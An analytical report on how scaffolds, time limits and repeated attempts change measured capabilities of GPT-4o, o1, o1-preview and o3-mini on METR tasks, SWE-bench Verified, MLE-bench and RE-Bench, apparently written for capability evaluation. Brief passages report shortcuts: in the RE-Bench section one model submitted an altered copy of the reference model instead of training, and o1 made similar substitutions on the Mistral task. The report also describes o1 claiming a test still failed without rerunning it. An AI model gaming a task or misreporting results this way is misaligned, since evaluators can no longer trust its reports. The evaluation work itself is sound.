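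In a simple loop, the model would have submitted the broken program if that had been its first idea. In Triframe, a premature submission goes ahead only if it is chosen over five alternatives. The same applies to badly formed commands. If 30% of a model's commands were faulty and the faults were independent, all six options would be faulty less than 0.1% of the time.

The real benefit is smaller because the six proposals come from the same model reading the same transcript, so they will often share a fault. The raters also have to recognise the better command. This arrangement suits a model that judges actions better than it chooses them, which is roughly how METR described o1-preview.

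Triframe also uses much more computation. For each command it runs, the model produces a plan, six proposals and twelve scores, while the simple scaffold needs only one command. Any gain from Triframe therefore comes from both a better procedure and more text per step. That doesn't matter much for a risk test, since anyone willing to pay for the extra text could get the same gain.

The fit between model and scaffold still mattered for later models. In METR's preliminary measurements, OpenAI's GPT-5 seemed to do better with Triframe, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with a simple loop.

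### What changed for o1

METR's results for o1 followed the same pattern. OpenAI reported that an early version of o1 scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet when both used METR's basic scaffold. With an adapted scaffold that chose among six options at each step, o1 outscored Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which still used the basic scaffold, and matched people who had two hours per task.

This is the clearest sign in METR's work that a simple scaffold could hide much of what o1 could do. The model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed without any change to the model. OpenAI's harness for the replication tasks was also a simple loop, but it may have handicapped o1 less than METR's did. Unlike METR, OpenAI knew which tool formats o1 had seen in training, so it may have avoided some of the mismatches that METR ran into.

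METR did not regard the two-hour result as a good upper bound either. Its first efforts to adapt the scaffold had greatly improved the results, which suggested that more work would improve them further. It estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. o1 also solved a reasoning task that METR had never seen a public model solve, which involved working out the hidden rules of a complex environment.

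The share of failures that were spurious rose from 51% for GPT-4o to 70% for o1, but this doesn't show that o1 had more spurious failures. Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 runs, 31 for spurious reasons and 29 for other reasons. A better reasoner might have the same 31 spurious failures but only 13 others. It would fail only 44 runs, but 70% of those failures would be spurious. A model that reasons well but handles tools badly will therefore have a high percentage of spurious failures.

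Kwa and colleagues later examined 32 failed runs by o1. In 16 of them, the model abandoned the task too early, submitting a nonsensical or unchecked answer. Seven runs failed because of mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic, and six because of poor planning or choice of tools. Only two failed because the model kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 12 of 31 sampled failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4.

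Kwa and colleagues gave two possible reasons why o1 had a high number of failures from giving up early. This might be a quirk of o1, or o1's failures might have come from harder tasks. A scaffold could try to prevent early quitting by telling the model how much budget remains and sending it back to check its work. But if o1 gave up because it was stuck, a reminder to continue might only have prolonged the failure.

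Kwa and colleagues also gave o1 and GPT-4o six real jobs from one of METR's own code repositories, and the repository's maintainers graded the results. o1 scored well on two jobs and zero on the other four. GPT-4o had partial success on one and almost none on the rest. Both models failed a job that involved adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer did it in five minutes, but an outside contractor needed an hour and a half, mostly because they didn't know the code, so the job was harder than it looks. Six jobs are too few for a reliable comparison, but the results show that an adapted scaffold didn't make o1 dependable on small, well-defined software jobs.

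### How much the fixes might add

thezvi called METR's o1 result "rather scary" and argued that removing even some of the spurious failures would be a big leap. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, replied that METR's definition of "spurious" was rather broad and included many problems that small changes to a scaffold would not easily solve. From experiments with earlier models, Chan estimated that a small amount of effort could fix about half of the issues METR classed as spurious.

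Chan agreed with thezvi's wider point that it was hard to put an upper limit on o1's abilities. Chan suggested giving testers an advantage over later users, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse or permission to fine-tune it a little. If the model still fails with that help, ordinary users are less likely to succeed. In its o1 tests, METR was instead partly at a disadvantage, because it lacked basic information about how OpenAI had trained the model to use tools.

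If a share f of failures are spurious, and repair turns a share r of those into successes, the success rate would rise from s to s + (1 − s) × f × r.

Suppose each model starts with a success rate of 40%, a figure chosen only for the example. For GPT-4o, f is 0.51, and the patching experiment suggests that r is 0.4. Multiplying them gives about 0.20, so repairs would turn about a fifth of the failed runs into successes and raise the success rate to 52%. For o1, f is 0.7. If r is 0.5, based on Chan's estimate, repairs would turn 35% of the failed runs into successes and raise the success rate to 61%.

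These figures are illustrative and very sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. The patching experiment had only ten runs, so a standard 95% interval for r extends from about 12% to 74%, which would put GPT-4o anywhere from 44% to 63%. The true value could also lie outside that range, because METR chose runs that it expected to be easy to rescue and corrected only one type of mistake. METR weighted the scores by family and length but did not weight the failed runs this way, so the 51% can't be applied directly to the overall score.

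The o1 figure is the most that small repairs could add, because Chan estimated how many issues testers could fix, not how many repaired runs would succeed. A repaired run can still fail for another reason, as six of the ten GPT-4o runs did. If only 40% of o1's repaired runs succeeded, its gain would be about 8 points instead of 21. But months of work on the scaffold might fix problems that a small effort can't.

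The same arithmetic does not apply to OpenAI's replication tasks, which were harder than the tasks METR chose. The formula would raise GPT-4o's pass rate on them from zero to about 20%, but a long, difficult run can contain several mistakes that would each ruin it. If a run contained three, and testers had a 20% chance of repairing each one, they would rescue fewer than 1% of the runs.

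## The same models on software tasks with other scaffolds

METR could only estimate how many failures a better scaffold would have prevented. The evidence on software repairs is more direct, because several teams ran the same model in different scaffolds and counted the bugs it fixed. They used SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark OpenAI used to score GPT-4o and o1 on software tasks.

### How the benchmark works

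Each of the 500 tasks starts from an issue, usually a bug report, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub about one of 12 open-source Python projects. The projects' maintainers have since fixed all the issues. Hidden tests grade the model's patch, including tests that came with the maintainers' fix and older ones that check whether the rest of the program still works.

One task comes from SymPy, an algebra library. A user had reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs kernS on that expression and checks the answer.

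OpenAI drew the tasks from SWE-bench, an older and larger benchmark. OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of the original tasks, three to a task, and rejected a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. This removed 68% of the tasks, mostly because the tests would fail correct solutions or the issue was too vague. The developers judged that 196 of the 500 tasks in the final set would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

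The choice of tasks can change a score as much as the choice of scaffold. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o fixed 16% of the bugs in the original benchmark and 33.2% in the Verified set. A fair comparison of scaffolds therefore has to use the same tasks.

### A fixed pipeline and a free agent

In SWE-agent, an early scaffold for this benchmark, the model works in a loop, reading files, editing them, running commands and choosing its next step after each result. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Agentless* that such loops gave the models of the time too many chances to go wrong. An agent might take 30 or 40 turns on one bug, and an early mistake could mislead it for the rest of the run. In Agentless, the scaffold OpenAI later used for o1, the program sets the order of the work and the model only answers a question at each step.

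Agentless first locates the fault. On the SymPy bug, it would show the model the issue and a tree of the project's file names, and ask which files look suspicious. It would also search the project for code that resembles the text of the issue. It keeps three files and shows the model only the headings of their classes and functions. The model picks the relevant ones, reads that code in full and names the places to change. Agentless repeats this last step to get four sets of places, in case one is wrong.

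The model then writes ten patches for each set, 40 in all. Each patch contains a short piece of the existing code and its replacement, so the model never has to rewrite a whole file.

Finally, the program selects one patch. The model writes a test that should reproduce the bug, and the program runs the test on the unrepaired code to confirm that it does. The program also runs the project's existing tests on every patch and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It narrows these to the ones that pass the new test, or keeps them all if none pass. It then submits the most common patch among those left.

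Much of the score depends on how the program chooses among the model's patches. Xia and colleagues measured this effect with GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 bugs. When the program submitted the most common patch, it fixed 77 bugs. Adding the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding tests that the model wrote raised it to 96. At least one of the 40 patches was correct for 126 bugs, so the same patches could score anywhere from 26% to 42%, depending on how well the program chose.

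A fixed pipeline can't go back to an earlier step. *PatchPilot* (2025), a paper on a competing system, points out that if every patch fails the tests, Agentless can't revise where it located the fault or improve the patches. A free agent can read the error message and try something else, but this only helps if the model uses the feedback well.

### Scores for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini

Two of the scores in the table come from outside developers. In January 2025 the chief technology officer of Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, published results for a custom agent built on o1. The London startup Cosine built its agent, Genie, on a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter for AI engineers, reported Genie's score.

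| Model | Scaffold | Source and date | Attempts and selection | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | public, not named | OpenAI, August 2024 | single-attempt score | 19% |
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent | Xia and colleagues, 2024 | one patch submitted | 23.2% |
| GPT-4o | Agentless | OpenAI, August 2024 | one run, default or documented settings | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | Agentless | Xia and colleagues, 2024 | 40 patches, one selected | 38.8% |
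| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | Genie | Latent Space, 2024 | not given | 44% |
| o1, near-final | Agentless | OpenAI, December 2024 | average of up to five tries | 40.9% |
| o1, later version | Agentless | OpenAI, January 2025 | average of up to five tries | 48% |
| o1 | custom agent | Weights & Biases, January 2025 | five runs, one selected | 64.6% |
| o3-mini | Agentless | OpenAI, January 2025 | average of up to five tries | 39% |
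| o3-mini, non-final | OpenAI's internal tools | OpenAI, January 2025 | average of four tries | 61% |

A score near 40% on 500 bugs has a standard error of about 2 points, so differences of one or two points mean little. OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 bugs for its January 2025 scores, as it did for the 19% score.

Scores listed under the same model name can also come from different versions of the model. Xia and colleagues list Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33.6% with SWE-agent and 49% with another tool-using agent, but they identify only the second as the October 2024 version. Some of the 15-point difference may therefore come from the newer model, although Anthropic, which makes Claude, has written that scores on this benchmark can vary significantly with the scaffold even when the model stays the same.

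### How much GPT-4o gained

GPT-4o's best score without fine-tuning was about twice the 19% in its system card, though a change of model version may explain part of the difference. OpenAI and Xia et al. both tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with Agentless, but their scores differed by 5.6 points. This is probably because the scaffolds differed. OpenAI later said it had used Agentless 1.0, while the paper by Xia et al. describes a version that its developers had improved.

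Xia and colleagues also list GPT-4o at 26.2% with the Navie scaffold and 38.4% with AutoCodeRover-v2. Agentless fixed 78 more bugs than SWE-agent, far too many to be due to chance. Upgrading from GPT-4 to GPT-4o within SWE-agent fixed only four more, so the scaffold mattered much more than the choice between these two models.

Agentless was therefore a sensible choice for OpenAI in the summer of 2024. Though simple, it did better with GPT-4o than the more elaborate agents Xia and colleagues compared it with. It also cost less than SWE-agent, at $0.70 rather than $2.53 per bug on the Lite set.

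Genie's 44% score reflects more than its scaffold. According to *Agentic Coding Strides Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Cosine fine-tuned GPT-4o and gave it a larger context window. Genie worked in a loop of finding information, planning, writing code and running it. The result still counts for a risk rating because OpenAI's framework called for tests of fine-tuned models. But the 5-point gap between Genie and the best Agentless score could come from the training, the loop or the larger window.

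OpenAI kept using the 33.2% figure for GPT-4o after others had exceeded it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* (2025) reports a score of 54.6% for GPT-4.1, 21.4 points above GPT-4o's, which implies 33.2% for GPT-4o. Xia and colleagues had already obtained 38.8% with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* also reported that adding three simple instructions to the prompt was alone enough to raise GPT-4.1's internal score on this benchmark by close to 20%, and that they turned the model from something like a chatbot into an agent that pushed the work forward by itself. METR had found GPT-4o submitting answers too early, a habit such instructions might correct. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions very closely, so GPT-4o might have gained less.

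### What o3-mini gained from tools

The comparison that best isolates the scaffold's effect involves o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025. It scored 39% with Agentless and 61% with OpenAI's internal scaffold, which let it edit files and debug its code repeatedly. OpenAI described the internal scaffold as "representing maximum capability elicitation" and reported both scores at high reasoning effort. Both scores are averages over separate tries, so neither involves picking the best of several patches.

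Two differences remain. OpenAI ran the tool-based test on a version of o3-mini slightly different from the released one, which is unlikely to explain much of the 22-point gap. The scoring also differed, but with Agentless, OpenAI left out most tries that produced no patch, which can only have narrowed the gap.

Some of the gap may have come from formatting. OpenAI said that the error rate didn't significantly affect the tool-based results, "unlike Agentless", which suggests that o3-mini sometimes failed to produce a patch in the format Agentless required. The rest probably came from the tools, which let o3-mini run code, see it fail and fix it.

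o3-mini could also do very badly with tools. OpenAI tested whether its models could reproduce code changes that its own employees had made, and o3-mini scored 0%. The model often tried to call a Bash tool that didn't exist, even though the prompts gave several examples of the correct format and the program kept telling it that its calls were wrong. These tasks may also have been harder than the public bugs, so the format may not explain the whole failure.

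A later chart from OpenAI, published with its open-weight gpt-oss models, puts o3-mini at 49.3%, roughly halfway between the two earlier scores. Such scores depend partly on the harness, which OpenAI doesn't always publish. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, found that OpenAI had disclosed neither the tools nor the harness behind gpt-oss's own scores. When Mavrin gave the smaller gpt-oss model no tool descriptions, it still called tools it had learned in training. Mavrin rebuilt the tools from those calls and wrote a harness that used the model's native message format. The model then scored 60.4%, compared with OpenAI's published 60.7%. An outside tester who didn't know which tools the model expected would have had trouble getting that result.

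### What o1 gained, and from what

With Agentless, o1 outscored o3-mini 48% to 39%. In January OpenAI gave only o3-mini the internal tools, so its published ranking of the two models on this benchmark depended on the scaffold. OpenAI cited o3-mini's performance on it when rating that model Medium for autonomy.

The Weights & Biases agent ran o1 in a loop with tools for running code and editing files, which OpenAI had said o1 did not support. The agent fixed 323 of the 500 bugs, which showed that o1 could work well in this setup.

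Its developer ran o1 at high reasoning effort and gave it a custom code editor that took up little of the context window. GPT-4o summarised the history of each run. The developer also addressed particular weaknesses. For example, o1 sometimes edited a file and then claimed that a test still failed without rerunning it. The scaffold let o1 register commands to run automatically after every edit, so it always saw the latest test result. The prompt listed conditions for finishing, including that o1's own test must fail on the original code and pass on the repaired code. METR had general repairs like these in mind when it called a failure spurious.

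The Weights & Biases agent scored almost 24 points higher than the near-final o1 with Agentless, but the two setups differed in several ways.

About 7 of those points came before anyone changed the scaffold, when OpenAI's own score for o1 rose from 40.9% to 48%. OpenAI had left out 23 bugs from the later test, but this can explain only a little of the rise. Even if o1 had failed all 23, removing them would have raised its December score only to about 43%. Most of the rest probably came from a newer version of o1, because OpenAI took its January comparison figures from the latest versions of its released models.

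The other 17 points include the effect of running the agent five times on each bug and choosing one result. Weights & Biases did not publish a score for a single run. *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1*, from the coding-assistant company Augment Code, reported a gain of 3–8% from combining several runs. If that means percentage points and also holds for the o1 agent, a single run would have scored about 57–62%. That leaves roughly 9–14 points for the tools, the prompt and the extra computation within each run.

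The Weights & Biases agent chose among its runs without seeing the hidden tests, so this selection is legitimate elicitation. But the 64.6% score doesn't measure how reliable o1 was on a single run.

Augment Code also concluded that scores depended largely on model quality and that improving the prompt eventually stopped helping. Both conclusions are compatible with a large gain for o1, which had started from a scaffold without tools.

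### Tuning, leaked answers and faulty tests

The Weights & Biases developer ran 977 evaluations over about two months before reaching 64.6%. Some of the improvements would help with any software bug, but others may suit only these 500 tasks or these 12 projects. METR's guidelines avoid this problem by having testers improve the agent on separate practice tasks. The published account doesn't mention doing this, so the agent might have scored lower on bugs its developer had never seen.

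A model may also remember the answers, because the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI warned of this when it released the benchmark, and published evidence of it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). It had GPT-5 question three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks.

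OpenAI did not include GPT-4o or o1 in that test, so it doesn't show how much either had memorised. Memory is also a poor explanation for the gaps between scaffolds, because a model has the same memory in both and using it would raise both scores. A scaffold with more room for trial and error might help the model make better use of a half-remembered fix, but probably not enough to account for 22 points. After reading thousands of transcripts, the Weights & Biases developer thought o1 relied less on prior knowledge of these projects than earlier models had.

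Faulty tests, by contrast, make models look worse. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its later model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. Some tests required details that were not in the issue. For example, the tests for one task failed correct solutions that lacked a function called get_annotation.

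That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If o1 solved none of them with either scaffold, it scored about 57% on the remaining tasks with Agentless and 77% with the Weights & Biases agent. The faulty tasks would then have made the gain from the better scaffold look smaller than it was. The assumption may be too strong, since a model can guess a required name or remember it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

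OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Later in 2026, it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests that let incomplete fixes pass, so faulty tests can also inflate a score.

Other organisations have responded to the same problems. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and notes that it significantly upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026. The maintainers of SWE-bench acknowledge that their main leaderboard mixes simple loops with systems that make several attempts and review them. They have added a separate ranking for comparing the models themselves.

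These criticisms mostly concern using the benchmark to rank the newest models, which now solve most of the solvable tasks. They matter less for comparing one 2024 model in two scaffolds, because both runs use the same faulty tests.

### From bug fixes to autonomy

These gains are harder to apply to the autonomy tests. Most of the SWE-bench bugs would take a programmer less than an hour to fix, and a solution is a single patch to existing code. The replication tasks also required the model to set up unfamiliar systems. OpenAI wrote that SWE-bench covered only a narrow part of what Medium autonomy involved.

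Agentless can't do that, because its fixed steps only produce patches. GPT-4o's gain from it is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4o would have done on the replication tasks with a better scaffold. The gains for o1 and o3-mini are more relevant, because both came from letting the model act, see the result and try again. OpenAI's terminal harness for o1 already ran the model's commands, so o1 had at least part of that advantage. OpenAI could still have added the automatic checks, the summarised history and the strict conditions for finishing.

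## The same models on machine-learning tasks with other scaffolds and more time

A model that repairs software well may still be unable to improve itself, because that would require training and improving models. Two benchmarks test skills closer to this. OpenAI built MLE-bench and later used it to test o1. METR built RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts given the same amount of time. Researchers varied the scaffold, the time limit and the number of attempts on these benchmarks, so we can compare how much each one helped.

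### Kaggle competitions as a test

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) selected 75 of Kaggle's thousands of completed competitions for *MLE-bench*. They estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution to each, excluding the time spent training models. They rated 22 competitions as low complexity (under two hours), 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high (more than ten hours).

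For each competition, the agent receives a description and a dataset, and has 24 hours on a machine with one mid-range GPU. It must train a model and submit a file of predictions for test cases whose answers it can't see. It can run a program to check the file's format any number of times, but the program doesn't show the score. The rules forbid the agent to write predictions from its own knowledge or look up other people's solutions.

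Chan and colleagues then place the submission on the competition's final human leaderboard. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% in a competition with 1,000 teams or more, and in the top 40% in one with fewer than 250. The main score is the share of attempts that earn a medal of any colour. A perfect score is nearly impossible for a person, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions.

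The comparison with people is approximate. Kaggle often keeps its test data private, so Chan and colleagues made new test sets from the public data for many competitions. The agents could also use newer methods than many of the original competitors had.

### How AIDE searches

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe a scaffold that the company Weco AI built for this kind of task. It treats machine-learning engineering as a search among possible scripts. Each script trains a model, tests it on a part of the training data that the script has set aside, and writes a file of predictions. AIDE looks for the script whose model scores highest on the set-aside data.

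AIDE keeps every script in a tree, with each new script branching from the one it modifies. It follows a fixed rule to choose each step, starting by prompting the model for several independent drafts. If a script crashes, AIDE gives the model the error and prompts it for a repair, up to a set number of times. Otherwise, it takes the best working script and prompts the model for exactly one change, so that it is clear whether that change helped.

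In an invented example, the competition is to predict taxi fares. The model writes three draft scripts. One crashes because of a misspelled column name, and the model repairs it. The best of the three is off by $3.60 on average. AIDE then prompts the model to make one change to that script. The model adds the distance between pick-up and drop-off, and the error falls to $3.20. The next change raises the error to $3.40, so AIDE returns to the $3.20 script. When time runs out, AIDE submits the predictions of the best script in the tree.

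This design removes two of the problems that METR found in its own transcripts. The model can't stop early, because the program decides when the run ends. And the transcript can't fill the context window, because AIDE gives the model a short summary of earlier scripts and their scores instead of the full history.

AIDE needs a numeric score to rank scripts, which Kaggle competitions provide but most replication tasks do not. Because it always builds on the current best script, it can also miss an approach that scores badly at first but would have become the best after several more changes.

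Despite these limits, AIDE has lasted. *MLE-World* (2026) describes it as the base of most later agents for machine-learning engineering.

### GPT-4o in three scaffolds

Chan and colleagues ran the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in AIDE and in two general-purpose scaffolds, OpenHands and MLAB, in which the model chooses its own actions from a set of tools.

| Scaffold | Valid submission | Better than the median competitor | Any medal |
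|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| OpenHands | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| MLAB | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

GPT-4o won about twice as many medals with AIDE as with OpenHands, and about ten times as many as with MLAB. The number of valid submissions differed much less, so most of AIDE's advantage came from better solutions rather than fewer invalid submissions.

Much of the gap between the scaffolds probably came from how much of the allotted time each one used. With OpenHands and MLAB, GPT-4o tended to end its runs early, sometimes within minutes, although its instructions were to keep improving its score for the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting it for improvements until the time ran out or the tree held 500 scripts.

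Chan and colleagues had already repaired the obvious faults in all three scaffolds. For MLAB, they rewrote the description of the tool that ends a run so that the model would use it only after running out of ideas, and they truncated long file listings. GPT-4o still stopped early. A warning in the prompt was apparently much less effective than a program that didn't let the model stop.

Other failures occurred in every scaffold. The agents ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk and ended the run, and they rarely considered how long their code would take. They also didn't always use the format checker, which explains some of the invalid submissions. In slides for a 2025 talk, Chan and colleagues called scaffolds "still immature" and warned that it is easy to underestimate a model's ability.

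### o1-preview with and without AIDE

With AIDE, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of attempts, almost twice GPT-4o's rate. It submitted a valid file in 82.8% of attempts. It averaged seven gold medals across the 75 competitions. Kaggle requires five for its Grandmaster title, but some of these competitions did not award medals to the people who entered them.

Jiang and colleagues also compare o1-preview with and without AIDE on the 22 low-complexity competitions. The model won medals in 7.6% of runs without AIDE and 36.4% with it. The share of runs that beat the median competitor rose from 13.6% to 59.1%. These percentages are consistent with 66 runs per condition, three for each competition, which would mean 5 medals without AIDE and 24 with it. The sample is small and they were evaluating their own product, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

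A tester who hadn't given o1-preview a suitable scaffold would have missed most of what it could do on these competitions. But OpenAI used AIDE both in the MLE-bench paper and for the scores in the o1 card, so the published results already include the gain from that scaffold.

### More hours and more hardware

Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition instead of 24 and raised the limit on scripts tenfold. Its medal rate rose by about a third, from 8.7% to 11.8%. It won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and then added more slowly, although according to the slides it still made progress after 80 hours.

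The medal count sometimes fell during the run. AIDE picks the script with the best score on data the script itself set aside, but that script isn't always the best on the hidden test. As a result, AIDE didn't submit some of the improvements GPT-4o found in the extra hours.

Changing the number of GPUs made no clear difference. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of attempts without a GPU and 10.2% with two, both within the margin of error of the standard setup. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

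### More attempts

Repeated attempts helped more. GPT-4o won a medal in 17.0% of competitions when it had six attempts at each, about the same as o1-preview with one attempt. With eight attempts, o1-preview reached 34.1%.

To get these figures, Chan and colleagues ran each model many times and calculated how often a smaller number of runs would have included a medal. If c of n runs on a competition won a medal, the estimate for k attempts is

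pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. For example, if 2 of 16 runs won a medal, pass@1 is 12.5%, while pass@8 is 77%.

These results suggest that several fresh attempts were apparently a better use of GPT-4o's time than one long run. Each extra attempt adds no more to the score than the one before it, so the gain from one attempt to four must be at least three-fifths of the gain from one to six. This puts GPT-4o's pass@4 at 13.7% or higher for four 24-hour attempts, which take 96 hours, compared with 11.8% for the single 100-hour run. The comparison somewhat favours the fresh attempts, however, because pass@k assumes that someone can pick out the successful one.

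Repeated attempts helped o1-preview much more in some competitions than in others. If its chance of a medal had been 16.9% in every competition, eight attempts would have won at least one medal in 77% of them. The actual figure was 34%, so its successes were concentrated in the same competitions, and it could be expected to win nothing in eight attempts at about two-thirds of the 75.

Chan and colleagues found little sign that GPT-4o relied on memorised solutions, a risk with public competitions. It did no better on competitions whose web pages and discussions its base model seemed to know well. When they rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to hide their origin, GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4%, compared with 8.5% for the originals.

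### A later scaffold for o1-preview

The official leaderboard, in OpenAI's code repository *mle bench*, has one later result for a 2024 model. In May 2025, a scaffold called R&D-Agent scored 22.4% with o1-preview. On the same leaderboard, AIDE scored 17.1% with the same model and the same 24 hours, slightly above its score in the paper.

R&D-Agent divides the work between two modules. *ReX-MLE* (2025), a paper on a medical-imaging benchmark, describes a Researcher that proposes directions to explore and a Developer that fixes errors and improves the code. The scaffold can follow several lines of work at once.

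| Complexity | Competitions | o1-preview with AIDE | o1-preview with R&D-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22 | 35.9% | 48.2% |
| Medium | 38 | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| High | 15 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| All | 75 | 17.1% | 22.4% |

The gain is unlikely to be due to chance and amounts to about four more medals per pass through the benchmark. Nearly three of the four came from the low-complexity competitions. The new scaffold added almost no medals on the medium-complexity competitions, which make up half the benchmark.

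Both scaffolds did better on the high-complexity competitions than on the medium ones. Complexity measures how long an engineer needs, but medal thresholds depend on the number of teams, so bronze may be easier to win in a difficult competition with few entrants than in a simple one with thousands.

The repository also lists four competitions whose files leak the answers. Exploiting all four could account for a gain of four medals, but R&D-Agent probably didn't do that. The leaderboard doesn't mark its entry as using leaks (though it relies on developers to report them), and two of the four competitions have medium complexity, where R&D-Agent gained almost nothing.

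Most other entries used newer models, so they can't show what GPT-4o or o1-preview might have done. R&D-Agent scored 30.2% in August 2025 with a combination of o3 and GPT-4.1, and 35.1% a month later with GPT-5, in half the time. By November 2026, *Pro² Agent* (2026) reported medals in 57 of the 75 competitions, or 76%. The rise from 17% to 76% reflects two years of improvement in both models and scaffolds. R&D-Agent's score rose by almost 8 points between May and August 2025 with a change of models, though updates to R&D-Agent may account for some of that gain. By comparison, o1-preview gained 5 points from the change of scaffold.

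### Whether a cleverer search would have helped

According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), Toledo and colleagues gained little in 2025 when they replaced AIDE's crude rule for choosing the next script with more advanced methods, including evolutionary algorithms. They kept the three requests AIDE makes of the model (draft, debug, improve), and these seemed to be the bottleneck. If the model proposes the same kinds of changes as before, a better way of choosing among scripts won't help much.

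*FML-bench* (2026) found similar results when it compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research problems. The simplest agent, which keeps a change only if it improves the score, did about as well as one that uses tree search, and both did much better than the other four.

How much tree search helps also depends on the model. *Reasoning as Gradient*, a Microsoft paper, used ten models to compare tree search with a method that relies more on the model's own reasoning about what to change. Tree search did better with weaker models, whose judgement is unreliable enough that trying many options helps, but worse with the strongest. GPT-4o is probably one of the weaker models, so AIDE's tree search suited it well.

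Scaffolds still mattered. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) found that the same model could perform very differently from one scaffold to another. Scaffolds differ in their prompts, tools and error handling as well as in how they search, and OpenHands and MLAB did worse than AIDE largely because of problems such as stopping early.

Training may have been more promising than any of these. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), a Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters learned by trial and error on Kaggle tasks from MLE-bench. It beat GPT-4o in 9 of 12 tasks, even though GPT-4o was given several scaffolds, and its average score was 17.7% better than GPT-4o's with the best scaffold for each task. The comparison is uneven because only the small model was specialised, but it suggests that training GPT-4o for this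 work could have improved its results a good deal.

### RE-Bench and its human experts

MLE-bench compares agents with people who entered competitions years ago, under different conditions, and often worked on them for months. METR designed RE-Bench, published in November 2024, to compare agents and people given equal time. It has seven research-engineering tasks, and each agent run has access to the same computing hardware as a human run.

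Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, explained the tasks in The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast interview recorded in December 2024. In one, the agent must build a language model without using division or exponentiation, so it has to invent substitutes for several standard components. In another, it receives a model with shuffled word representations and must fix it without knowing what is wrong. In a third, it must write a scaffold that helps the older GPT-3.5 solve Rust programming problems.

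Each task starts from a working but poor solution, which scores 0. A score of 1 means matching a reference solution that took an expert much more than eight hours. METR recruited 61 machine-learning professionals and graduate students for 71 eight-hour runs, which averaged 0.64. Participants could browse the web and use AI assistants.

### Many short attempts

People spent the first hours getting to know the problem and scored little, then improved quickly. Agents made progress almost at once but tended to get stuck later.

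METR therefore let the agents divide their time. An agent with eight hours could make 16 attempts of 30 minutes, each from a clean start, and keep the best result. Parikh said that for all of the models this did "much, much better than one long eight-hour run." The best length varied, and in later tests METR used 30-minute runs for DeepSeek-V3 and two-hour runs for o1.

Taking the best of several runs can raise an agent's score a lot without making the agent more capable. If a 30-minute run scores 0.5 one time in ten and 0.1 otherwise, a single run averages 0.14, while the best of 16 averages 0.43. More attempts would never raise the score above 0.5 unless some run built on what an earlier one had achieved.

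This kind of selection is fair on most RE-Bench tasks because agents can check their score as they work, but it isn't fair where luck could decide the outcome. In one small task, the agent has to predict good settings for a larger model. METR left that task out of its later tests because an agent with many attempts could score well from one lucky guess.

Shortcuts were another problem. In a task to speed up a training script, one model skipped the training and submitted a slightly altered copy of the reference model. OpenAI's staff had found similar substitutions when they read o1's passing runs on the Mistral task.

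### Two, eight and thirty-two hours

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when given two hours, but half as high when given 32 hours.

Jiang and colleagues report that o1-preview with AIDE was ahead of the human experts within the first six hours, after which the experts overtook it. The podcast's host put leading models between the 10th and 40th percentile of the experts over eight hours. According to Parikh, even with 64 hours the agents came only somewhat close to what people achieved in eight, and they used far more GPU time in total.

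The human figures beyond eight hours are estimates. For the 32-hour figure, METR took the best of four different experts' eight-hour runs, just as it took the best of many runs by an agent. One person working for 32 hours could use what they had learned in the first eight, so the true human lead was probably larger.

o1-preview had one clear success that doesn't show in the averages. Using AIDE, it sped up a kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU, more than any of the nine human experts did. AIDE is best suited to this kind of problem because each version of the program is short and can be timed immediately to see if it is faster. AIDE did worse on tasks that had large codebases or needed several steps to make an improvement. On the Rust task, it kept making small patches to the same solution instead of trying a new strategy.

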